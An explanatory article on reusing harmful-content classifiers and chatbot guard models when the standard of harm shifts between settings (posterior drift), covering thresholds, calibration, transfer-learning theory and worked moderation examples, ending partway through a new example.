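# Reusing a harmful-content classifier where the meaning of harm has changed: posterior drift and its limits

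## What a decision rule is, and how the meaning of harm can shift under it

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates whether a post, an image or a chatbot's answer breaks some standard of acceptable content. Social networks, newspaper comment sections, games and marketplaces use classifiers to remove posts or send them to human moderators. Companies that offer AI chatbots use classifiers called guard models to check what the user asks and what the chatbot replies. To train a classifier, developers need thousands of examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless. These labels are slow and expensive to collect, so operators often reuse a classifier that somebody else trained for a different site.

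The same text may deserve a different verdict in a new setting. A slur counts as abuse in the comments under a newspaper article but can be a greeting in a forum for the group it insults. Statisticians who study this kind of reuse call the classifier's original setting the *source* and the new one the *target* (many papers write P and Q). The probability that a piece of content is harmful, given what it says, is its *posterior*. When the same content has different posteriors in the source and the target, statisticians call the difference *posterior drift*. The target can be another company's platform, or the same platform a year later, after its owners have rewritten the rules.

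### From content to verdict

Most classifiers work in two steps. A neural network gives the content a score between 0 and 1, then the classifier flags the content if the score is above a threshold. This whole procedure is the *decision rule*, and its boundary separates flagged content from the rest.

ResponseGuard, a guard model that Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes, is a compact example. The model takes in the user's request, the chatbot's answer and an image if there is one, and condenses them into one long list of numbers. It then compares that list with six reference lists that it learned in training, two for safe content and four for harmful content. Call the resulting similarities z_safe and z_harm. The score is

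p = σ(z_harm − z_safe), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and an answer equally close to both groups gets exactly .5. As the chatbot writes, the system runs ResponseGuard after every sentence and cuts the answer off as soon as p reaches a threshold τ. Everything the network has learned about harm enters this decision through p, and the operator chooses only τ.

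For content x, p should estimate the posterior η(x), which is the fraction of posts that labellers in a given setting would label harmful, among all posts that look just like x to the classifier. A posterior of .70 means that such posts get the harmful label seven times in ten, not that they are mildly harmful. Because the posterior depends on the setting, there is a source posterior η_S and a target posterior η_T. A classifier trained only on source labels can at best estimate η_S.

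### Where the threshold belongs

Suppose flagging a harmless post (a false alarm) costs c_FA and leaving a harmful post up (a miss) costs c_miss, while correct verdicts cost nothing. If the operator flags a post with posterior η, the post is harmless with probability 1 − η, so the expected cost is (1 − η) · c_FA. If the operator leaves it up, the expected cost is η · c_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

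(1 − η) · c_FA < η · c_miss,

and solving for η gives

η > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

The right-hand side is the optimal threshold. When the two errors have equal costs, it is 1/2, so the rule picks the more likely label. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the formula for arbitrary costs and noted that standard learning algorithms implicitly use a threshold of 1/2 because they aim to maximise accuracy. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/4, and it is optimal to flag some posts that are probably harmless. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) instead treats a false alarm, labelling a good edit as vandalism, as the worse mistake, and tries false-alarm costs from 1 to 50 times the cost of a miss. At a ratio of 50, the formula gives a threshold of about .98. In practice, the best threshold on the validation data was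 already 1 at ratios above 30, which made that classifier useless.

The rule that applies this threshold to the true posterior is the *optimal rule*, or Bayes classifier. No other rule based on the same content has a lower expected cost. It still makes mistakes, because three in ten posts with a posterior of .70 are harmless, and either verdict, applied to all such posts, will be wrong for some.

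All of this assumes that the score is the posterior. Such a score is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the posts that score .8 are harmful. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that with calibrated scores the operator can compute the threshold from the costs alone, and without them has to find it by trial on labelled data. Guard models have not been reliably calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found average errors of 14.4% for the best model on user requests and 11.4% for the best on chatbot answers, where anything above 10% typically counts as poor. Several of the models put most of their predictions at 90% confidence or more. The newer LLaDA-Guard has an average error of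 8.75%, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), but the same tests show that Qwen3Guard is still wrong too often when it is more than 90% confident, even though it is among the best at telling harmful from harmless content.

Calibration also depends on the site. A classifier's scores can be perfectly calibrated on the site where it was trained and badly miscalibrated on another, even if nothing went wrong in training.

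### Five kinds of post

In an invented example, a general news site's comments fall into five kinds, each a fifth of the total: ordinary disagreement, untargeted swearing, reclaimed slurs (members of a group using a slur for themselves), coded attacks on a group (innocent-looking phrases that insiders recognise as insults), and direct threats. The source posteriors are .05, .70, .80, .30 and .95, in that order. The site's labellers dislike swearing, usually read reclaimed slurs as insults and miss most coded attacks.

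With equal costs the optimal rule flags swearing, reclaimed slurs and threats. For each flagged kind it errs with probability 1 − η_S, and for each unflagged kind with probability η_S, so its error at home is

(.05 + .30 + .20 + .30 + .05) / 5 = .18.

It gets 18% of posts wrong and no rule could do better. There are three basic ways in which the next site can differ.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of content changes and the posterior of each item stays the same. Say the company also runs a gaming forum under the same rules and with the same labellers, where half of all posts are untargeted swearing and the other four kinds share the remaining half equally. The error of the old rule rises to 22.5%, because more of the posts are now of a kind on which the labellers themselves are divided. Yet the old rule is still the best one available. As *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier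 Transfer Learning* (2017) puts it, equal posteriors imply the same optimal decision functions. A rising error rate is thus no proof that the rule is wrong for the new site. (A real classifier can still do badly under covariate shift if the new site is full of content it hardly met in training, since its estimate of η_S will be poor there.)

Under *label shift*, harmful content becomes more or less common, while harmful posts look the same as before and so do harmless ones. This happens when a team trains a classifier on a collection that is half harmful and half harmless, then installs it on a live site where 5% of posts are harmful. Posteriors do change in this case, and Elkan worked out by how much. Stated in odds, η / (1 − η), the result is that every post's odds change by the same factor. Here the overall odds of harm fall from 1 to 1/19, so each post's odds are divided by 19. A post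 with a posterior of .95 in the training collection has odds of 19 there, but on the live site it has odds of 1, or a posterior of .5, even though the meaning of harm has not changed.

*Posterior drift* occurs when people judge harm differently or the same words have come to mean something else. For example, the target might be a forum that a minority community runs for itself, with the same mix of posts as the news site. Its moderators do not mind swearing, can tell when a slur has been reclaimed, and recognise coded language.

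| Kind of post | η_S | η_T | Source's optimal verdict | Target's optimal verdict | 2\|η_T − 1/2\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | .05 | .02 | leave | leave | .96 |
| Untargeted swearing | .70 | .10 | flag | leave | .80 |
| Reclaimed slurs | .80 | .20 | flag | leave | .60 |
| Coded attacks | .30 | .75 | leave | flag | .50 |
| Direct threats | .95 | .95 | flag | flag | .90 |

On this forum the news site's rule errs on

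(.02 + .90 + .80 + .75 + .05) / 5 = .504,

or 50.4% of posts. The target's own optimal rule, which flags only coded attacks and threats, errs on

(.02 + .10 + .20 + .25 + .05) / 5 = .124.

The old rule does slightly worse than tossing a coin for each post, and a good deal worse than switching the classifier off. A forum that flagged nothing would be wrong only about the harmful posts, which are 40.4% of the total. Most of the old rule's errors are false alarms, which affect 35% of all posts, while misses affect 15.4%. The forum's operator would notice nothing odd in the classifier's output. The posts are the same in both places, so the scores are too, and the rule flags 60% of posts in each.

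### Where the extra 38 points come from

The gap between 50.4% and 12.4% is the *excess error*, the part of the error that a better rule could remove. For a sort of post with target posterior η_T, flagging it is wrong with probability 1 − η_T and leaving it up is wrong with probability η_T. The worse verdict therefore has an error probability higher by |1 − 2η_T|, or 2|η_T − 1/2|. The old rule adds error only in the *disagreement region*, the content on which it and the target's optimal rule give opposite verdicts. The excess error is the sum of 2|η_T − 1/2| over that region, with each sort of post weighted by how common it is. The identity holds for any classifier, and *K-NN active learning under local smoothness assumption* (2020) quotes it as a well-known result.

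In the example the region consists of swearing, reclaimed slurs and coded attacks:

(.80 + .60 + .50) / 5 = .38.

The excess error from drift therefore depends on how much content lies in the disagreement region and how firmly the target's labellers hold the opposite view. If the forum's moderators were nearly split on coded attacks, with a posterior of .55, the old rule would still give the wrong verdict on every one of them, but this would add 2 points of error instead of 10. A large change in posterior can also add no excess error. If the posterior for direct threats had dropped from .95 to .60, the verdict would have stayed the same, and so would the excess error.

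With unequal costs, the weight becomes (c_FA + c_miss) · |η_T − t|, where t is the threshold, and the region where the rules disagree changes shape. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, t = .25. The news site's rule now flags coded attacks too, since .30 exceeds .25, while the forum's rule still leaves swearing and reclaimed slurs alone. The two sites now agree on coded attacks, although no labels have changed. The excess cost is .16 per post, counting a false alarm as 1. Two settings that are incompatible for an operator more concerned about false alarms can therefore be compatible for one more concerned about misses.

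### What different authors mean by posterior drift

Everyone who uses the term "posterior drift" means that the posteriors differ, but they vary in what else they assume. A theorem proved "under posterior drift" may therefore rest on an assumption that a moderation problem violates.

Definitions of posterior drift differ on whether the mix of content must be the same in both settings. Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, require it to be the same and treat posterior drift as a separate assumption from covariate shift and label shift. Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, require only that any content that appears in the target could also have appeared in the source. Under this looser definition, label shift is a special case of posterior drift in which every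 post's log-odds move by the same constant. In the five-kinds example, the log-odds move by different amounts. Between the news site and the forum, the odds that swearing is harmful fall by a factor of 21, while the odds for coded attacks rise by a factor of 7.

The other question is how much the two posteriors may differ. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, gives the strictest definition. It requires an identical mix of content and a strictly increasing function that links the two posteriors, so that if one post is likelier to be harmful than another in the source, it is likelier in the target as well. Scott also studies a wider class that keeps the ordering but lets the mix change, and shows that label shift belongs to it. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, instead require the posteriors to lie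 on the same side of 1/2 for every item, so the optimal verdicts never conflict. Neither condition holds between the news site and the forum, because coded attacks rank fourth of five in the source but second in the target, and three of the five verdicts flip.

More recent work drops both restrictions. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) keeps the mix of content fixed, lets the posteriors differ in any way, and assigns a signal strength of zero to source labels wherever the two optimal rules disagree. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts a difference as posterior drift only if the best rules for different settings contradict each other on a non-negligible share of content. By that standard, most of what Cai and Wei analyse would not be drift. The broad sense, any difference between η_S and η_T, is the most useful for moderation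 because an operator seldom knows in advance whether the new site preserves the old ranking or the old verdicts. Part of the old rule can survive only if it preserves one of them.

### Why the same post gets a different label

The most obvious reason the meaning of harm shifts is that written policies differ. *Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms* (Arora, Nakov and colleagues, 2021) compares the terms and conditions of 42 platforms, from Facebook and Twitter to dating apps and investment forums. Facebook, Twitter and Google had explicit rules on self-harm, while Apple and Amazon did not mention it. Facebook explicitly prohibited sexual solicitation, but Twitter's terms did not mention it. A keyword search found hate speech and graphic content in the terms of all but one of the 42 platforms, yet half of the health forums had no explicit rule on self-harm, even though one would most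 expect it there. The comparison is some years old, and the absence of a rule is weak evidence that a platform permits something, since a general ban on illegal or obscene material may cover it. Two sites that both forbid hate speech can also disagree about reclaimed slurs, so comparing headings, if anything, understates how much policies differ.

Even under one policy, the label depends on who applies it. Zhu, Deng and colleagues describe a dataset about age in which five people rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two found it very positive, two somewhat positive, and one very negative. About 40% of labels in the dataset conflict. A language model that saw only the sentence predicted an individual rater's label correctly 49.1% of the time. When the researchers added the rater's profile, including details such as age and the region where the rater grew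 up, accuracy rose to 90.5%. These labels rate sentiment on a five-point scale, so the size of the effect may not carry over to judgments of harm, but the researchers note that annotators often disagree about toxicity too.

How to model such raters is open to dispute. Cai and Wei consider crowdsourcing, where many cheap workers and a few experts answer the same question. In that setting it is reasonable to assume that the crowd does no worse than guessing, and hence that its majority agrees with the experts' majority. This treats disagreement as noise around one correct answer, which seems right for a blurred photograph of a dog but doubtful for a reclaimed slur. Raters from outside the community may consistently lean the wrong way, and collecting more of their labels would then only make the classifier more confident in the wrong verdict.

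Posteriors can also differ when policy and raters are identical, because the text leaves something out. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain slur is harmful 95% of the time when an outsider writes it and 5% of the time when a member of the group does. The classifier sees only the words. If outsiders write five-sixths of such posts on the news site, the posterior there is

5/6 × .95 + 1/6 × .05 = .80,

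and if they write one-sixth of them on the forum, the same sum gives .20. These are exactly the figures for reclaimed slurs in the table, and no one has disagreed with anyone. Images work the same way. Arora and colleagues mention the Hateful Memes Challenge, a set of more than 10,000 memes that Facebook released, which includes "benign confounders": near-copies of hateful memes in which a changed picture or caption makes the result harmless. A classifier that reads only the caption cannot tell some of these pairs apart.

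Whether a change counts as posterior drift therefore depends partly on the classifier's inputs. If the input includes the author's group membership, the move from the news site to the forum is, for this slur, only covariate shift. The mix of authors differs, but each combination of author group and text keeps the same posterior, so one rule works for both sites. Without that information, rewording the policy would not help, since both sites already have the same one.

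## When the old rule survives: the same verdicts or the same ranking

The news site's rule fails on the community forum because the optimal verdicts differ on three of the five kinds of post. Many moves do less damage. Sometimes the source labels are merely noisier than the target's and the optimal verdict on every post stays the same, so the operator can keep the old rule. Sometimes the verdicts change, but the ranking of posts from least to most likely to be harmful is the same in both settings. The operator can then keep the old scores and move the threshold.

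### Careless labellers, same verdicts

Suppose the community forum pays crowd workers to label its training posts. The workers know the forum's standards but are careless, and they give the wrong label three times in ten, whatever the post. The crowd is now the source and the forum's own moderators are the target. A post that the moderators would label harmful with probability η_T gets that label from the crowd with probability

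η_S = .7 · η_T + .3 · (1 − η_T) = .3 + .4 · η_T.

The posterior falls from .95 to .68 for direct threats and from .75 to .60 for coded attacks, and it rises from .02 to .31 for ordinary disagreement. Every posterior moves towards 1/2 but none crosses it, so a classifier that learned the crowd's posterior perfectly would give the same verdicts as the forum's optimal rule.

Cai and Wei cover this example and many less regular ones with two conditions, which must hold for every post:

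(η_S − 1/2)(η_T − 1/2) ≥ 0

|η_S − 1/2| ≥ C · |η_T − 1/2|^γ

The top line keeps both posteriors on the same side of 1/2. The bottom line sets a minimum for the source's distance from 1/2, which is the strength of the signal in its labels. Cai and Wei call γ the *relative signal exponent*. The careless crowd has γ = 1 and C = .4, because its signal is always .4 times the moderators'.

When γ is larger than 1, the source signal can fade faster than the target's as posts become more borderline. A high γ describes labellers who are reliable on clear cases but close to guessing on hard ones. If γ = 2 and C = 2, a post with a target posterior of .95 has a target signal of .45, and its source signal must be at least 2 · .45² = .405, which is nearly as strong. A post with a target posterior of .55 has a target signal of .05, and its source signal can be as weak as 2 · .05² = .005, which corresponds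 to a source posterior of .505. An average of k labels is typically off by about 1/√k, so it takes around 1/.05² = 400 labels to tell .55 from .5, and around 40,000 to tell .505 from .5.

The conditions preserve the verdict only at a threshold of 1/2. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/4, and all of the crowd's posteriors lie above it. The old rule would then flag the whole forum, including ordinary disagreement.

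### What a million source labels are worth

To say how quickly a classifier learns from such labels, Cai and Wei need to assume something about the target as well. One assumption is that similar posts have similar posteriors. If each post is a list x of d numbers, then

|η_T(x) − η_T(x′)| ≤ C_β · ‖x − x′‖^β, with β between 0 and 1.

At β = 1, the posterior changes at most in proportion to the distance between two posts, and a smaller β allows sharper changes over short distances. The other assumption, the *margin condition*, limits the share of borderline posts. The share with a target signal below t is at most C_α · t^α, so a larger α means fewer borderline posts. Cai and Wei also require that posts in both settings fill the same region of the d-dimensional space, without very sparse or very crowded spots.

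A rough argument then gives their error rate. Imagine a classifier that judges a new post by averaging the labels of the most similar posts, and let δ be the weakest target signal it can detect. The neighbours must be so close that the posterior has not changed by more than about δ, which allows a radius of about δ^(1/β). A ball of that radius holds a share of about δ^(d/β) of all posts. Detecting a signal of δ takes about 1/δ² labels, so the target sample must satisfy n_T · δ^(d/β) ≈ 1/δ², or

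n_T ≈ δ^(−(2β + d)/β).

With source labels the radius is the same, but the signal is only about δ^γ, so the ball must hold 1/δ^(2γ) labels:

n_S ≈ δ^(−(2γβ + d)/β).

The two samples are equally useful when they reach the same δ. Solving for n_T gives

n_T = n_S^((2β + d)/(2γβ + d)).

This is what n_S source labels are worth in target labels, and Cai and Wei call it the effective sample size. The excess error follows from δ too. The classifier goes wrong mainly on posts with a signal below δ, which make up a share of at most about δ^α, and each adds at most 2δ. With both samples together, the excess error is therefore of the order of

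(n_S^((2β + d)/(2γβ + d)) + n_T)^(−β(1 + α)/(2β + d)).

Cai and Wei prove that this rate is *minimax*, meaning that, up to a constant factor, no classifier can guarantee a smaller error for all pairs of settings that meet the conditions. The formula also holds when n_T = 0, so a classifier trained on enough source labels can get arbitrarily close to the target's optimal rule without any target labels.

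For β = 1, d = 10 and a million source labels, with constants ignored, the exchange rate is as follows.

| γ | Exponent | Worth in target labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 3,500,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | .86 | 139,000 |
| 5 | .60 | 4,000 |

At γ = 0.5, the source labels are clearer than the target's own on borderline posts, so each source label is more informative than a target label. At γ = 5, a forum with 5,000 labels of its own would not double its effective sample by adding the million source labels.

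Cai and Wei assume nothing about how smoothly the source posterior varies. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, add a smoothness β_S for the source and find that the rate improves once β_S exceeds γβ_T, where β_T is the target's smoothness. The source posterior then changes slowly enough that a classifier can average over a wider neighbourhood without adding much bias. For example, with no target labels, d = 10, γ = 2, α = 1, β_T = 1/4 and β_S = 1, halving the excess error takes about 4.2 million times as many source labels under Cai and Wei's rate and 4,096 times as many under the faster rate.

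All these figures depend on exact agreement between the verdicts. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, allow the source's boundary to be tilted slightly against the target's. In their model n_S source labels are worth about

s² / (1/n_S + τ²)

target labels, where s is the strength of the part of the source signal that points in the target's direction and τ is the largest possible tilt. As n_S grows, this levels off at s²/τ². If s is ten times τ, a source collection of any size is worth no more than about 100 target labels, because several target boundaries fit the same source data and only target labels can tell them apart. An operator who is merely fairly sure that the verdicts agree should therefore not count on the million.

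Chen and Feng also show that two sources can agree with the target on every verdict and still differ in how useful they are for training. A classifier trained on pooled data makes its remaining mistakes where the pooled signal is weak. If the target's signal is strong in those places, each mistake adds a lot to the classifier's error on the target.

### A vote among neighbours

Cai and Wei reach the optimal rate with a *weighted nearest-neighbour classifier*. To classify a post, it finds the k_S most similar source posts and the k_T most similar target posts, takes a weighted average of their labels (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and flags the post if the average exceeds 1/2. A target label gets weight δ and a source label gets weight δ^γ, where δ comes from the rough argument. These weights equal the signal each label carries on the hardest posts the classifier can still classify reliably.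 With a million source labels, 100,000 target labels, β = 1, d = 10 and γ = 2, δ is about .36. The classifier then uses 32 source posts and 3 target posts, and each source label counts .36 times as much as a target label.

In practice nobody knows β or γ, so Cai and Wei also give a version that does without them. It puts both samples together and adds neighbours one at a time, starting with the closest. After each step it computes

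r = k_S · (a_S − 1/2)² + k_T · (a_T − 1/2)²,

where a_S and a_T are the average labels among the source and target neighbours so far. If the two averages fall on opposite sides of 1/2, it uses only the larger of the two terms. It stops when r exceeds (d + 3) · log(n_S + n_T), a level that chance alone is unlikely to reach, and goes with the side that has the stronger evidence. In the example the level is about 181. If all the neighbours agree, the classifier needs 724 of them, and if they are source posts that split 60 to 40, it needs about 18,000. Not knowing β and γ costs only a logarithmic factor in the sample sizes. Liu and colleagues' version adds source and target neighbours in a fixed proportion, which takes about half as many steps when the samples are equally large.

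The tests on real data are small and do not involve moderation. Cai and Wei classified satellite images as farm or forest, using 50 expert labels and between 25 and 800 labels from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. Their classifier did better than a comparable method that pooled all the labels, most clearly with 100 to 400 volunteer labels. Liu and colleagues predicted the outcome of Australian credit applications with 100 target labels. Their method was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Cai and Wei's, 56.2% for ordinary nearest neighbours on the pooled data, and 52.4% for nearest neighbours on the target data alone. Most of the gain over using the target data alone came from adding the source data, and the careful weighting added about a point.

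### Hundreds of dimensions

A modern classifier uses a language model to turn each post into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers, and with that many dimensions the excess error falls very slowly as labels are added. With β = 1 and α = 1, halving the excess error takes 64 times as many labels when d = 10. When d = 768, a common size, it takes 2^385 times as many, a number with 116 digits. Both source and target labels are almost useless here for a method that relies on close neighbours, because in 768 dimensions hardly any post has one. This is the only reason the exchange rate between the two kinds of label looks excellent. Even at γ = 5, a million source labels are worth about 868,000 target labels.

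The true situation is probably better, since embeddings may vary in far fewer directions than they have numbers. In an experiment in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), language models wrote variations on medical texts, which had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 10 to 21 for one model and 4 to 32 for another, in a space of 768. At d = 20, halving the excess error takes about 2,000 times as many labels, which is still a lot but no longer absurd. However, these were variations on single texts, and the posts on a whole site may well vary in more ways. Intrinsic dimension also depends on the purpose of the embedding. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) compares models that take an instruction along with the text, and finds that instructions for classification or clustering tend to give a lower intrinsic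 dimension than instructions for search, by more than 10 on average.

Cai and Wei's density assumption rules out data confined to a thin surface in a larger space, but they expect similar results under weaker assumptions. Their rate is also a worst-case guarantee, and a real posterior may have much more structure than smoothness alone. For moderation, the formula is more useful for explaining how source labels lose value than for predicting any classifier's error.

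### Different verdicts, same ranking

Cai and Wei's conditions fail as soon as a new policy changes the right verdict on some borderline posts. Wang and Ning list several later models that let the verdicts differ, most of which need labels from the target. Scott takes a different route and assumes only that a strictly increasing function φ links the posteriors:

η_S(x) = φ(η_T(x)) for every post x.

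*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) gives a medical example of the shared ranking. If a smoker is more likely than a non-smoker to have a diagnosis in one population, the smoker is also more likely to have it in the other, although both probabilities may change. Neither Scott's assumption nor Cai and Wei's implies the other. For example, every post can get the same verdict in two settings even though which of two harmful posts is worse differs between them.

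Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls the increasing link "a strong assumption" that may hold less often than one would hope. Under this assumption, the source posterior, a single number, contains all the information the text gives about the target label. If a post with swearing and a post with a reclaimed slur had the same score on the old site, they would have to be equally likely to be harmful on the new one.

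Even when the link exists, the operator still doesn't know where to put the threshold. To make the fewest errors, the operator should flag posts with η_T above 1/2. These are the posts with η_S above φ(1/2), but φ is unknown. Knowing what share of the new site's posts is harmful is not enough to find the threshold. Suppose a new site has the same five kinds of post in equal numbers, ranks them as the news site does, and knows that 40% of its posts are harmful. Its posteriors for threats, reclaimed slurs, swearing, coded attacks and disagreement could be .90, .60, .40, .08 and .02, or they could be .70, .60, .55, .10 and .05. Both lists average .40 and keep the old order, but the operator should flag swearing only under the second.

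Tasche finds the same problem in credit risk, where a bank may have a good estimate of how many borrowers will default without knowing which ones. In one example, the target share of defaulters was 5%, and seven recalibration methods matched it or came very close but implied very different posteriors. The probability that a randomly chosen defaulter would rank above a randomly chosen non-defaulter ranged from .80 to .95, depending on the method. An operator who has labels from the target can estimate φ with isotonic regression, a standard technique, but otherwise has to assume its shape.

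### Setting the threshold from unlabelled posts

Scott avoids this problem by changing the goal. Suppose people check every flagged post but can check only a share b of all posts. The best rule then catches the most harmful content while flagging no more than b. Scott calls this criterion the *controlled discovery rate*. Review capacity is limited in practice. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, which is 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

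With a fixed number of reviews, reviewers catch the most harm on average by checking the posts most likely to be harmful. If a reviewed post had a lower η_T than an unreviewed one, swapping the two would catch more. The optimal rule therefore flags the top share b of posts by η_T. Under an increasing link, these are also the top share b by η_S, so the source classifier can find them. The cutoff score depends only on how the new site's posts score, so the operator needs target posts but no target labels to set it.

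Suppose a site gets 200,000 posts a day and its moderators can check 4,000, so b = .02. The operator runs the old classifier on a sample of 10,000 recent posts, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes the 9,800th as the threshold. When capacity changes, the operator picks a different score from the sorted list.

A change in the mix of content requires a new sample but no new labels. On the news site, a budget of 20% covers exactly the direct threats. On the gaming forum where half the posts are swearing, threats make up only 12.5%, so the same budget covers all of them and 60% of the reclaimed slurs, which come next in the order. Since the slurs all have the same score in this simplified example, the rule must pick among them at random, which Scott's theorem allows.

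Scott also bounds the share of posts on which the estimated rule and the optimal one differ. One part of the bound comes from errors in the source scores. The other shrinks like √(log n / n), where n is the number of posts in the unlabelled sample. Ignoring an unknown constant, that is about .03 for 10,000 posts and .01 for 100,000. Errors in the source scores are likely to be the bigger problem, because more unlabelled posts are easy to get. The guarantee also requires that anything posted on the new site could have appeared on the old one. If people have coined a phrase since the classifier was trained, the old site has no posterior for it, so it has no place in the ranking.

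Lykouris and Weng describe platforms that use reviewers differently. These platforms set two thresholds, removing the highest-scoring posts automatically, leaving the lowest-scoring ones up, and sending the rest to reviewers. In such a system, reviewers' time is better spent on borderline posts than on near-certain violations. But the threshold for automatic removal again depends on φ, because it reflects a judgment about when a post is harmful enough to remove, so a platform cannot set it from unlabelled posts.

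### The five kinds of post again

The move from the news site to the community forum violates both sets of assumptions, yet a new threshold still helps a great deal. The news site's scores put threats first, then reclaimed slurs, swearing, coded attacks and disagreement. A single threshold can only cut this list at some point:

| Kinds flagged, from the top of the source's list | Error on the forum |
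|---|---|
| None | 40.4% |
| Threats | 22.4% |
| Threats, slurs | 34.4% |
| Threats, slurs, swearing (the old rule) | 50.4% |
| Threats, slurs, swearing, coded attacks | 40.4% |
| All | 59.6% |

The best cut, which flags only threats, removes 28 of the 38 points of excess error. It still errs on 22.4% of posts, against 12.4% for the forum's optimal rule. The remaining 10 points all come from coded attacks, which no threshold can flag without also flagging slurs and swearing. (To find out which cut is best, the forum needs some labels of its own.)

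When reviewers can check only a limited number of posts, the loss from reusing the old rule depends on how far down the ranking they get. The next table gives the share of the forum's harmful posts that they would catch.

| Share of posts reviewed | Using the news site's ranking | Using the forum's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 47% |
| 40% | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 62% | 94% |
| 80% | 99% | 99% |

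With a 20% cutoff, the old ranking is perfect because threats come first on both sites. With a 40% cutoff, reviewers see reclaimed slurs instead of coded attacks and miss nearly half of the harm. The old ranking therefore only has to put the right posts above the cutoff, and the order within each side doesn't matter.

Real classifiers make the same sort of mistake. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services and found that they had trouble with implicit hate speech that contains no obvious trigger words. Among the missed hateful posts it examined, implicit wording accounted for about 20% of the misses and the presence of positive words for about 10%.

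Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, provide the best evidence on how useful a ranking can be to a platform. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 under Twitter's policy, then scored the tweets with the best available classifier for each language. No threshold caught most of the hate without flagging many harmless tweets. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were profane or aggressive without attacking a protected group, much like the swearing in the example. Yet about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Since only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, someone reviewing that top 3.2% would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample.

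That is a strong case for using an imperfect ranking to direct human review, but not for letting it remove posts by itself. It also doesn't show that Scott's assumption holds on Twitter, since a ranking can be useful without being the best possible. The benefit still depends on how much moderators can review. Tonneau and colleagues simulated review with the number of moderators Twitter had reported, ranking tweets by score and early engagement. On average, this prevented 24.5% of users' engagement with hate.

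A wrong ranking can also prevent its errors from being discovered. Lykouris and Weng point out that platforms learn only from posts that reach a reviewer. If coded attacks score too low for review, nobody labels them, and the next version of the classifier has no labelled examples of them to learn from.

### Which policy changes keep the order

The ranking should survive a change of policy under a simple model of labelling. Suppose labellers judge how severe each post is and call it harmful if the severity passes a cutoff c that the policy sets. Their judgments of a post vary around its average severity s, so the posterior is F(s − c), where F is an increasing function. A stricter policy lowers c and raises every posterior, and a laxer one does the reverse, but the posts stay in the same order.

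If the scatter has the common bell-like shape called logistic, a new cutoff multiplies all the odds of harm by the same factor. Suppose the news site relaxes its policy so that all odds fall by a factor of 6. The posteriors for threats, slurs, swearing, coded attacks and disagreement become .76, .40, .28, .07 and .01, and the old rule now misclassifies 32.7% of posts. Raising the threshold on the old scores from .50 to .86 flags only threats and cuts the error to 19.9%, the lowest any rule can achieve. Cai and Wei's conditions fail because the verdicts on slurs and swearing have changed, but Scott's assumption holds exactly.

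A site makes this kind of change when it goes from banning all insults to banning only severe ones, provided its labellers still mean the same thing by severity. A site also makes it when it tells labellers to give posters the benefit of the doubt, if they apply the instruction equally to every sort of post.

The ranking changes when a policy changes what counts towards severity. An exemption for reclaimed slurs moves one kind of post down the list past others. A ban on coded attacks moves one kind up, as does extending protection to a group that the old policy left out. A policy that becomes stricter about one category and laxer about another will usually change the ranking too, even if it is presented as a relaxation overall. The news site and the forum differ in what they count, since the news site's labellers object to rude language while the forum's moderators object to hostility towards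 the community, and a post can show either without the other.

The old ranking can also fail without any change of policy. When the classifier sees only the words, a different mix of authors can make a slur less likely to be harmful than posts it used to outrank. None of these failures shows up in the unlabelled posts.

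## When verdicts reverse and there are no new labels

Suppose the news site's owner opens the community forum and reuses the old classifier there. The owner has all the news site's labels and soon has millions of unlabelled forum posts. The right verdict has reversed on three of the five kinds of post, and no threshold on the old scores can fully fix that. More unlabelled posts will not help, because they look the same whether or not the verdicts have reversed.

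### Two forums with identical posts

Forum B is an invented counterpart to the community forum, here called forum A. Members post the same things on both, in the same proportions, but forum B's moderators take the opposite view of the three contested kinds of post.

| Kind of post | η_S | η_T on forum A | η_T on forum B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | .05 | .02 | .02 |
| Untargeted swearing | .70 | .10 | .90 |
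| Reclaimed slurs | .80 | .20 | .80 |
| Coded attacks | .30 | .75 | .25 |
| Direct threats | .95 | .95 | .95 |

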